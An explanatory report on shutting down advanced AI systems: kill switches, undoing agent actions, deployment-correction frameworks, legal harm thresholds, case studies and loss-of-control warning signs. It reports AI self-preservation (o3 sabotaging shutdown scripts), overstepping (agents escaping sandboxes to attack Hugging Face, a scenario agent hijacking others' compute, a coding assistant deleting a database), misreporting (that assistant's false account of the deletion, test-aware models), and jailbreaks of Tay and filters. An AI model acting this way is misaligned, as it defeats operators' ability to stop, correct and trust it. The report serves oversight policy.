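# When to shut down an advanced AI system: criteria, thresholds and reliable procedures

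## What does it mean to shut down an AI system?

An AI system consists of a trained model and the software, hardware and accounts it works through. Shutting it down means stopping it from running, temporarily or permanently. In public debate, the means of doing this is usually called a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. It gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process once conditions become hazardous.

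The comparison with a refinery is limited because a refinery has one site and one operator. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) may be running in several data centres at once and acting through accounts at many other companies. Someone else may also hold a copy of it.

### What is running when an AI system runs

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of stored numbers. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, and each running copy is called an instance. Ending one instance doesn't affect the others or the weights, so the operator can start a new one at any time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

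An instance only produces output, and another program must act on that output for it to have an effect. In *The Law of Stop*, a law article on interrupting AI systems, Perez (2026) gives the example of a model told to send an email. The model outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. That program uses credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. An agent is an instance that has tools like this program and takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal.

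So there are at least two places to intervene. Perez prefers to intervene in the program because it is conventional software, so revoking a credential or closing an account will stop it whatever the model produces. But a deployed agent works through several such programs, run by different companies. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

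Copies are a separate problem, because anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights have been published or stolen. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for businesses, notes that cutting users off from a data centre works for nearly all current systems, since they run there. Stopping a system on a local device requires remote access to the device and a user who does not disable the shutdown mechanism. In remarks reported in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, the former board member, named harder cases: systems on computing power outside US jurisdiction, and systems running fully autonomously on hardware that the person trying to stop them does not control.

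### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose a company gives an agent its unpaid invoices and a credential for its bank account. The agent prepares 400 payments and submits them as a batch. An employee then notices that many of the account numbers are wrong and cuts off the model. By then, the bank has accepted 250 payments, and the other 150 are waiting in a queue on the company's server. The model produces no new output, but the bank will still carry out the 250 payments unless someone persuades it to hold or return them. The other 150 go out too, because the program that sends the queued payments has a valid credential and needs nothing more from the model.

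*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, describes an agent's state at time *t* as a pair (*E*, *W*), where *E* is the information the agent is working from and *W* is the set of changes its actions have made to the outside world. An operator can always roll back *E* by cutting off the later part of the agent's context (the text it is working from). How much of *W* anyone can roll back depends on the action. Reading an invoice leaves nothing to undo. A payment to a wrong account may be recoverable, depending on who received the money. For other actions, no compensation exists or it would cost too much.

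Restarting the agent is also risky. If the company restores it from a state saved before the batch went out, the agent's context will contain no record of the 250 payments, and it may send them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, lists duplicate side effects like this among the most consequential recovery failures. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded offered any rollback mechanism. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a tool that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

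To deal with the batch, the employee therefore has to act on systems beyond the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of how attackers can exploit agents, lists the steps for a suspected compromise: revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues, and preserve logs and snapshots for the investigation. Freezing the queue would stop the 150 payments still in it. Holding all 400 for checking before sending any would have been better, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that such a holding area reduces irreversible mistakes. To recover the 250 payments already sent, the company depends on its bank and on logs that show which suppliers it has paid.

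### The range of responses

Between leaving a system alone and destroying it there are several steps, which differ in what they leave going.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Some users, tools, speeds or tasks | The rest of the system's work | Yes, often by changing a setting |
| Withdrawal from users | Customers' access | The developer's own instances; copies that others hold | Yes, though customers may have left |
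| Suspension | Every instance the operator controls | Copies that others hold; actions already sent | Yes, as long as the weights are safe |
| Halting of training | Further changes to a model, or work on a new one | Every version already in use | Yes, from the last saved state |
| Deletion | Any future run from the holder's own copies | Copies that others hold; actions already sent | No, short of training the model again |

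Halting of training fits awkwardly into this order. A developer can stop a training run without any customer noticing, and it can withdraw a model from the public while it goes on training the successor. An order to "shut down" a system is incomplete until it settles which of these activities it covers. "Termination" is ambiguous in a similar way. It means a shutdown that is meant to be permanent, but the holder may archive the weights, in which case a later decision can still reverse it, or delete them. (When deletion is justified is a question for later in the report.)

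In practice, a mild measure can turn into a severe one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The department told the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In the terms of the table, this was a restriction on certain users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide redeployment of Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

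### The Deployment Corrections framework

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a set of tools that a developer can combine when testing before release has fallen short. It covers cases where a very dangerous model reaches the public and cases where a model already in use becomes very dangerous.

The mildest measures restrict who can use an AI model. A developer can block particular people or groups, or limit access to an allowlist of approved customers. It can also cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications that other companies build on the model. It can filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in at once, or limit the model's ability to set its own sub-goals. It can bar high-stakes uses and cut the model off from outside tools. Shutdown is the most severe measure, and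 ranges from pulling the model off the market, through cutting power to the relevant part of a data centre, to destroying the model and its associated data. A developer may add a moratorium, keeping the model off until an independent review approves its return.

O'Brien and colleagues build a four-stage process around these tools, adapted from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, decides who has authority to act, and agrees fallbacks with customers whose work cannot simply stop. During monitoring, the developer watches for the triggers and separates real incidents from false alarms. Execution consists of containment, which limits the spread of the harm, and remediation, which fixes its cause. In recovery, the developer decides whether to bring the model back, and O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely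 high bar" if it has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

One invented scenario ends in a temporary shutdown. Company C offers a powerful model, Model C, over the internet, behind filters that have so far prevented misuse. Then the weights of a rival's model leak. People use the leaked model to write prompt injections, which are inputs crafted to get a model past its safeguards, faster than Company C can fix the weaknesses they exploit. Model C begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company first cuts off the users it has caught. It considers keeping approved customers connected, but concludes that attackers with the leaked model could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes all access. Safety-critical customers fall back to less capable systems or human staff. Company C then obtains the leaked model, trains its defences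 against it, tests the result, perhaps with outside certification, and restores service.

The scenario is useful because it shows why the rejected option, an allowlist, can fail. In many incidents an allowlist would be the obvious compromise between safety and continuity, but here it would have left the critical access route open.

Companies need to prepare for a shutdown in advance, partly because tests before release will miss problems. The methods are immature, some dangers appear only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and a deceptive model might behave well when it detects a test. Models also gain abilities after release, as users find new ways to connect them to tools or have them prompt themselves. Losses can also grow so quickly that a company must decide beforehand who may shut the system down. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that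 lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

The other reason is that stopping gets harder the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on either. Suddenly shutting down a model that hundreds of applications rely on would break them, and in some industries could lead to deaths. The developer also stands to lose its reputation and revenue, possibly to a less careful competitor. The report therefore advises developers to write a right to intervene into their contracts, and to make sure that guarantees of uninterrupted service do not push them into bringing a dangerous model back early.

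The scenarios are hypothetical, and the report has no data on how such plans perform. The Anthropic episode lends some support to the case for preparation, since a company able to sort its users by nationality could have complied without cutting off everyone else. The framework is explicitly limited to models whose access the developer controls, so it offers little once weights are public or stolen. It also deals mostly with access to the model. Its list of measures includes limits on tools and autonomy but omits revoking credentials and recalling actions that an agent has already sent, which is where the payments example went wrong.

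### Emergency stops and considered decisions

Another scenario in the same report contains two very different shutdown decisions about one model. Model D has been public for a week and has internet access. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests start to return answers unrelated to the question, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. Nobody yet knows that the cause is one instance, working on a user's request to develop a universal antiviral drug, which has been replacing other users' requests with its own sub-tasks to use their computing power. When users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers, who continue to get unrelated answers.

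By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody or something has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the playbook and shuts Model D down without asking anyone, judging that the risk is high, the problem is large and the cause is unknown. Technical evaluations later show that the model itself was responsible. The company then decides to shut the model down entirely, cancel its planned further training, and hold back earlier models until it knows whether they could do the same.

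The team leader could act without knowing what had happened, because something serious was under way and stopping the model would probably interrupt it. If the culprit had been an outside hacker, the mistake would have caused some hours of lost service. The company's later decision needed more evidence, because it was a judgement about what Model D is and was meant to last.

An emergency stop can be justified on thin evidence mainly because it is reversible. It should therefore preserve the model's weights, along with the logs and the state of running instances, which will inform the later decision about whether to delete the model. Deleting it in the first hour would destroy much of the evidence needed for that decision. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for cases in which people can no longer direct or stop a system, similarly separates containment from removing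 the threat. Containment must end the system's capacity to operate freely, but the system may survive in a contained state.

Stopping a system quickly still leaves less time to check whether the stop is warranted. Alex Goryachev reports on his own website that OpenAI told Congress on September 2, 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert before a stop. According to Goryachev, OpenAI also said it is building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, meaning cases in which a system pursues ends its developers did not intend. Thirty minutes is a short time for an investigation, but an agent that sends payments could send many before it is stopped.

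Even a reversible stop can cause harm. Perez points to process plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut down in a set order. Stopping an AI system partway through sending a batch of payments can also cause harm, and an emergency service losing its software in the middle of the night can cause more. A stop that would do more damage should require more evidence.

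A suspension can also become a termination through neglect. O'Brien and colleagues leave open what a company should do when it cannot resolve a risk and does not expect to for a long time. In that case, a model suspended one night on thin evidence could stay off for years without anyone deciding to terminate it.

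## How much harm or malfunction is enough to justify a shutdown?

Any AI system with hundreds of millions of users will harm some of them, as cars and medicines do. Harm alone can't be enough to justify a shutdown, because then no system so widely used could stay on. The decision should depend on what caused the harm and what else the operator could do about it.

### Malfunction, misuse and harm by design

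A malfunction occurs when a system does not work as intended, such as when a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Misuse occurs when someone uses a working system for a bad purpose. Harm by design occurs when a system does what its maker intended, for an ordinary user, and still causes harm.

*On Defining “Killer AI”* (Summers and Coronado, 2023), a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives examples of the last two. In an experiment, a researcher told an algorithm that searches for new drugs to look for toxic compounds instead, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. The algorithm worked very well, and the danger lay in what someone might do with the list. The other example is Molly Russell, a girl who took her own life in 2017. The coroner's inquest found that the algorithms of Instagram and Pinterest had flooded her feeds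 with content that romanticised self-harm and suicide. The algorithms were choosing content for a user, as the companies had built them to do, and nothing in that account suggests that they had malfunctioned.

Whether a behaviour is a malfunction depends on what the system is for, which is mostly up to its maker. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the EU's AI Act, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales and promotional materials. A company that advertises a system as a medical adviser therefore can't excuse wrong advice by pointing to small print that says otherwise. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

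These categories matter because they call for different remedies. An operator can often deal with a malfunction by repairing the fault or returning to an earlier version, and with some misuse by cutting off only the people responsible. Harm by design is harder to deal with because the system is doing the job it was built for, so there is no fault to repair and the company has the least reason to act. Outside authority is most needed for this kind of harm, but the laws covering it are the weakest, as the figures below show.

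### Tests for a stop

Severity depends on how many people are hurt and how badly. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act defines serious harm to health fairly broadly. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, the definition includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a stay in hospital, and treatment needed to prevent any of these. Summers and Coronado use a cruder scale with four levels: harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. They rank any death above any number of injuries because, they say, people can recover from injuries. But some injuries are permanent, and it seems wrong, when deciding on a shutdown, to rank a system that blinded a thousand people below one that killed a single person, as this scale would.

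Causation is harder to judge when a system only produces text or images and a person has to act on them. Summers and Coronado propose counting the "reactions" between the output and the harm, meaning separate decisions that each depend on the one before. Buying chemicals and renting a laboratory can happen in either order, so they count as one reaction, making the weapon. Using the weapon is another. The system is directly responsible if the count falls below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the possible harm. By this count, Molly Russell's death was one reaction away from the content she saw. A chemical attack is two reactions away from a list of compounds, but it could kill so many people that the system would probably still be responsible. Summers and Coronado give no numbers for the threshold and leave a panel of developers, academics and legislators to set it.

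This tests for blame, which is a poor guide to whether to stop a system. How much of the harm would end if the system stopped matters more. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains a test closer to this, excluding risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Shutting down a model that repeats a dangerous recipe protects few people if the recipe is in every university library. By contrast, in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the leaked model, cutting off access was the only way to stop the attacks through Company C's model, even though the company had done little wrong.

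Harm is more likely to recur when nobody knows its cause and when many people are exposed. Every instance of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them. In a service with 500 million weekly users, a fault that affects only one user in a million each week would affect about 500 people a week until somebody fixed it.

The decision depends on whether the harm can be reversed, as well as whether the shutdown can. A company can often repay lost money but can't undo a death, so it may be reasonable to investigate for a day before stopping a system that is causing only financial losses.

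Even severe harm may not justify a shutdown if a narrower fix is available. If blocking one tool ends the danger, turning off everything else causes disruption without improving safety. But the fix has to address the cause and be ready in time, and somebody has to check that it worked. Companies under commercial pressure will tend to overrate their own patches, so a fix that nobody outside the company has tested should count for less when lives are at stake.

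Finally, the operator has to weigh the harm against what users lose. People lose little if a chatbot they use for amusement suddenly disappears. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a business that relies on a model faces an interruption unless it has another model ready to take over.

### Four cases

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. By the next day, it had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer, according to Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). This happened partly because users had found that Tay would republish whatever they tweeted after the words "repeat after me", as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) explains. In a statement quoted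 in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay, which would make the incident misuse. But Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, also admitted a "critical oversight" for this specific attack, so the company should have foreseen this kind of misuse.

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay down after about 16 hours. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee apologised and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. The harm was limited to offensive speech, but it was almost certain to recur because people were provoking the bot on purpose. Removing the repeat function would not have been enough, since Tay had also begun to generate offensive messages of its own. Almost nobody lost anything when the day-old experiment went offline, so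 even modest harm was enough to justify stopping it. Microsoft saw no reason to withdraw its other chatbot, XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users in China.

On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. The bot posted drug-related tweets, and Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Five days earlier, the company had set a sensible condition for restarting Tay, but it didn't prevent this accident.

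Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopaedias, is a less clear case. Meta released a public demonstration of it in November 2022 and advertised it as able to summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. It wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding text that was often false. Users got it to produce invented references and an article on the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days but left the model available to researchers, so this was a withdrawal from users in the terms used earlier.

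Meta gave little explanation beyond thanking people for their feedback. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, complained that people had been casually misusing the model. Meta had advertised a tool for writing about science, and a tool that invents its sources fails at that job whoever is using it, even though some users were certainly trying to make it look foolish. Galactica malfunctioned by the AI Act's standard, which includes promotional material. The demonstration already carried a warning that the output could be unreliable, which was the obvious fix short of a shutdown, and no quick repair existed because the model invented facts in normal operation.

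Still, harm probably doesn't explain the decision to withdraw Galactica. Nobody showed that it had injured anyone in its three days online, and the false science people feared it would spread could do harm only if readers believed it and acted on it. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references, and kept it running. The difference probably had more to do with what each company had promised and with scientists' anger than with how dangerous the models were. A company may withdraw its own product for reasons like these, but they would be a poor basis for ordering anyone to shut a system down.

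Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the only one of the four cases with a serious physical injury. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver caused the first collision, and an attentive person in the Cruise car might have hit her too, but the dragging was a malfunction.

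California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident, on October 24. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in the meantime. The department judged that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise at first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had failed to point out what happened at the end.

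The dispute over the video matters because a regulator usually depends on the company's data to judge whether a fault will recur. If it can't trust the company's account, it can't rely on the company's repair either. The department had already tried a narrower measure in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Even the suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars to correct how they respond after a collision.

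Cruise claimed that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. If that was right, taking them off the road could mean more injuries overall. This argument deserves weight in general, but it depends on good data from the company making it, and the regulator had just concluded that Cruise's account of a serious accident was misleading.

The GPT-4o case shows what a narrower fix can do. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, and the new version became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

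It's hard to say whether ChatGPT's flattery was a malfunction or harm by design. OpenAI hadn't intended it, but the model had learned what its training rewarded. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, and people often like agreement. Returning to the old version ended the immediate problem, but because the fault was in the choice of reward, a lasting fix required OpenAI to change how it trained and tested its models.

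OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions late on April 27, a quick but partial fix, and began restoring the earlier version on April 28. Free users had it back by the next morning, and paying users were due to follow that day. The whole response took about four days. Turning ChatGPT off would have been faster, but it would have cut off 500 million people, most of whom faced no serious danger from flattery. OpenAI could remove the harmful change and keep the service running because it had a tested earlier version. The rollback removed only what the update had added, so any tendency to flatter that the earlier version already had remained.

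The most severe of the four harms drew the slowest response. Microsoft and Meta could shut down their systems within hours or days because they controlled them and had little to lose by doing so. In the Cruise case, a regulator had to learn what had happened from a company with a business to protect. The speed of a shutdown is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the system was.

### The figures in laws and bills

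None of these four stops was based on a numerical threshold, but several laws and bills now include one, as the table shows. The figures for New York come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the first version of the state's RAISE Act. The figures for the federal proposal come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

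| Law or bill | People | Money | Other triggers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Any death or bodily injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; some deception of the developer | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
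| New York RAISE Act, in effect from January 1, 2027 | The same | The same | The same | A report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure: "serious harm to property or the environment" | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | A report to the authorities, for high-risk systems |
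| EU AI Act, Article 93, for general-purpose models | No figure | No figure | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | The Commission may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| US AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on July 23, 2026 | 10 or more deaths from unintended conduct | $100 million or more in economic damage from unintended conduct | Loss of control; interference with a shutdown instruction; concealment from monitoring | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order measures up to a shutdown |

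In California, New York and the EU's definition of a serious incident, reaching the figure triggers a report rather than a shutdown. A law can reasonably require a report long before a shutdown would be justified. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Among the provisions in the table, only the federal bill links a number of deaths or dollars to a power to order a shutdown. Article 93 allows the Commission to request a recall but sets no such number.

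Negotiation also did much to shape the numbers. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the figure as more than 100 people. New York's first version used 100 or more, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Both states settled on more than 50, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they now share one definition of catastrophic risk. Neither text includes a reason for choosing 50, and it's hard to see what would justify that exact number.

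The laws' omissions matter more than their exact figures. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades control. The federal bill's casualty figure applies only to conduct that the developer or operator did not intend. Both mostly exclude harm from systems that work as intended. A recommendation algorithm that worked as intended and contributed to many separate suicides would be unlikely to meet either definition, and in California and New York the deaths would also have to arise from a single incident. The EU's definition is broader because it covers harm that a system causes indirectly. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* adds that the draft guidance considers both intended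 use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Does counting deaths or dollars act too late?

The obvious objection to a threshold of ten deaths is that ten people must die before it triggers a shutdown. Tay, Galactica, GPT-4o and Cruise, where one person was badly injured, all fell far below every American threshold, yet stopping or rolling back the system was reasonable in at least three of these four cases. A rule that permitted a stop only after ten deaths would have kept Cruise's cars on the road. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, whose contributors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues more generally that consequences imposed after a violation may not be enough for high-stakes systems, and that safeguards need to come before the harm.

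The delay can also be longer than it seems, and the system keeps running throughout. Deaths caused by a car are quick to count, but an economic loss of $100 million may take months to establish, and a company can dispute how much of it the system caused.

Defenders of numerical thresholds can reply that official discretion is worse. A power to shut down any system that seems "dangerous" would let an official punish a company for political reasons or help its competitor. An official can't easily invent ten deaths, and companies know in advance where a numerical line is. The World Economic Forum contributors also require that the behaviour a red line forbids be well defined and measurable. They admit that even a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. The US order against Anthropic's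 models in June 2026 shows that the worry about discretion is practical. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* recounts that the Commerce Department acted under export controls, with no harm threshold to meet.

The reply is a good one for compulsory shutdowns, but a numerical threshold removes less judgement than its defenders might want. The number of deaths is clear, but whether the AI system caused them often isn't. Someone still has to judge whether a model "materially contributed" to a death, in SB 53's phrase, or whether its developer intended the conduct.

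A numerical threshold can also apply before anyone has died. SB 53 uses its figure to define a risk, which is a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer has to assess that risk before release. The number then describes the size of the disaster to prevent, and the evidence can come from tests and near misses. The threshold loses some of its clarity, because people can disagree about a probability far more easily than about a death toll.

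A count of actual deaths or losses works best as the point beyond which a company can no longer argue that its system should stay on while it investigates. It should not be the minimum for every stop. A developer that can suspend its own system, or go back to last week's version, can act on much less harm, and Microsoft was right to act on offensive tweets alone. The federal bill seems to reflect part of the objection too, since three of its four triggers require no deaths or losses.

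## Should a system be shut down for escaping control before it has hurt anyone?

A threshold based on harm works only if somebody can still stop the system once the harm appears. Tay, Galactica, GPT-4o and Cruise's cars could all be stopped because they could do nothing to stay in operation. An agent that has gained access to other companies' computers may be impossible to stop by the time it has hurt people, because it may have collected credentials or started programs in places its operator can't reach.

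Lawmakers and developers have begun to treat loss of control as a danger in its own right. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the term appears in California's SB 53, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and some developers' safety policies. Shutting down a system because it has escaped control can mean stopping one that would never have hurt anyone. The case for doing so depends on what counts as losing control and how early anyone can detect it.

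### What counts as losing control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions of loss of control. The EU's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A usable shutdown trigger has to be something that happens before a system meets this stricter definition, because a shutdown after that point would come too late to work.

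People also disagree about why losing control is bad. Some regard it as a psychological harm in itself, but the more common view is that it is a hazard, meaning a state that can lead to harm. The hazard view gives a much better reason for a shutdown. An airline grounds a plane with a faulty rudder even if every flight so far has landed safely and no passenger is worried.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, grades loss of control by its results. Its researchers reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. They compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three degrees:

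- A **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage at which the US government treats an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** means human extinction.

These degrees help prevent confusion, since a law on "loss of control" could otherwise cover anything from a misbehaving chatbot to the end of humanity. But all three describe harm that has already happened, so an operator can't use them to decide whether to stop a system that has done none. Apollo Research's idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful here because it can apply before anything has gone wrong. Society is in this state when at least one highly advanced system has, or could get for itself, enough abilities, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a Bounded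 or Strict event.

People may create this state by giving a capable system wide access, or the system may exploit weaknesses to extend its own access. If people granted the access, restricting it is usually enough, because they can take it away. Apollo Research mostly advises restrictions of this kind, on where a system works, what it can reach and what it may do without asking. A system that has extended its own access is a stronger candidate for a shutdown, because its operator no longer knows everything it can reach and so can't be sure of having cut it all off.

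Barrett and colleagues set the threshold earlier. They use STAMP, a safety engineering method that treats a system as a controller keeping a process within set limits, called "safety constraints". If the process goes outside those limits, the controller has lost control, even if nobody has been harmed. In the related technique of STPA, an analyst lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, maps who controls what, and identifies which control actions would be unsafe. The analyst then looks for causes in the controller's rules, its model of the process, its sensors, its means of acting, and delays.

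For an agent on a company's network, the controller might be the on-call security team. Even with a working off switch, the team could lose control because it misread an alert or its monitoring missed something. This could happen even if the AI system was operating as its developer trained it to.

This standard identifies problems early, but it also covers many minor breaches. An agent breaches a constraint by opening a single forbidden file, and a developer that shut down a model after every such breach would never keep one running. Barrett and colleagues also analyze only a simple arrangement, leaving systems with many agents for later work.

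### Which signs could an operator see in time?

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven behaviours that could signal a coming loss of control and suggests ways of detecting several of them. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. The table adds other detection methods that follow from the paper's examples, and its last column is a judgement about whether an operator would notice the behaviour before serious harm.

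| Warning sign | What the system does | What an operator could look for | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Gains access, permissions or data beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers | Often, because the attempt leaves a record |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Changes to shutdown scripts; failed test shutdowns | Yes, if someone tests the shutdown |
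| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Differences between its statements and independent logs | Often, if such logs exist |
| Scheming | Covertly pursues other aims while seeming to comply | Gaps or inconsistencies in its written reasoning | Sometimes |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or influences its operators | Different treatment of different users | Rarely, since most users see nothing wrong |
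| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong aim in a new situation | Stated goals met by harmful means | Often only after a failure |
| Drift | Gradually becomes less safe in use | Worse results when the operator repeats old tests | Yes, but with no obvious moment to act |

The most useful signs that a system is escaping control leave a record outside the model. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then generated more than 4,000 fake user records and produced a false statement that nobody could restore the data. The assistant's account would have misled an operator who relied on it, but the database's logs could have shown the deletion. Shutdown tests can also provide clear evidence. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script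 in 79 of 100 initial trials.

Signs that require someone to infer a model's aims are weaker grounds for a shutdown. In one set of experiments, models acted covertly less often when they detected an evaluation, so good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. The categories of warning sign are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure computer code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. By that standard, nearly every coding assistant would show a warning sign of loss of control, and that can't justify shutting them all down.

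They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at Level 2 in isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 covers repeated patterns, or two signs in the same system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5 controls have failed and the harm is large.

The scale first includes measurable harm at Level 4, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that systems may be widely used by then. At the most severe levels, people may not have enough time to contain a problem after detecting it. This is a good argument for acting by Level 3. But the levels mix the condition of a single system with that of the whole industry, and they don't specify a response, so an operator would still have to decide what to stop.

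### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to build a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

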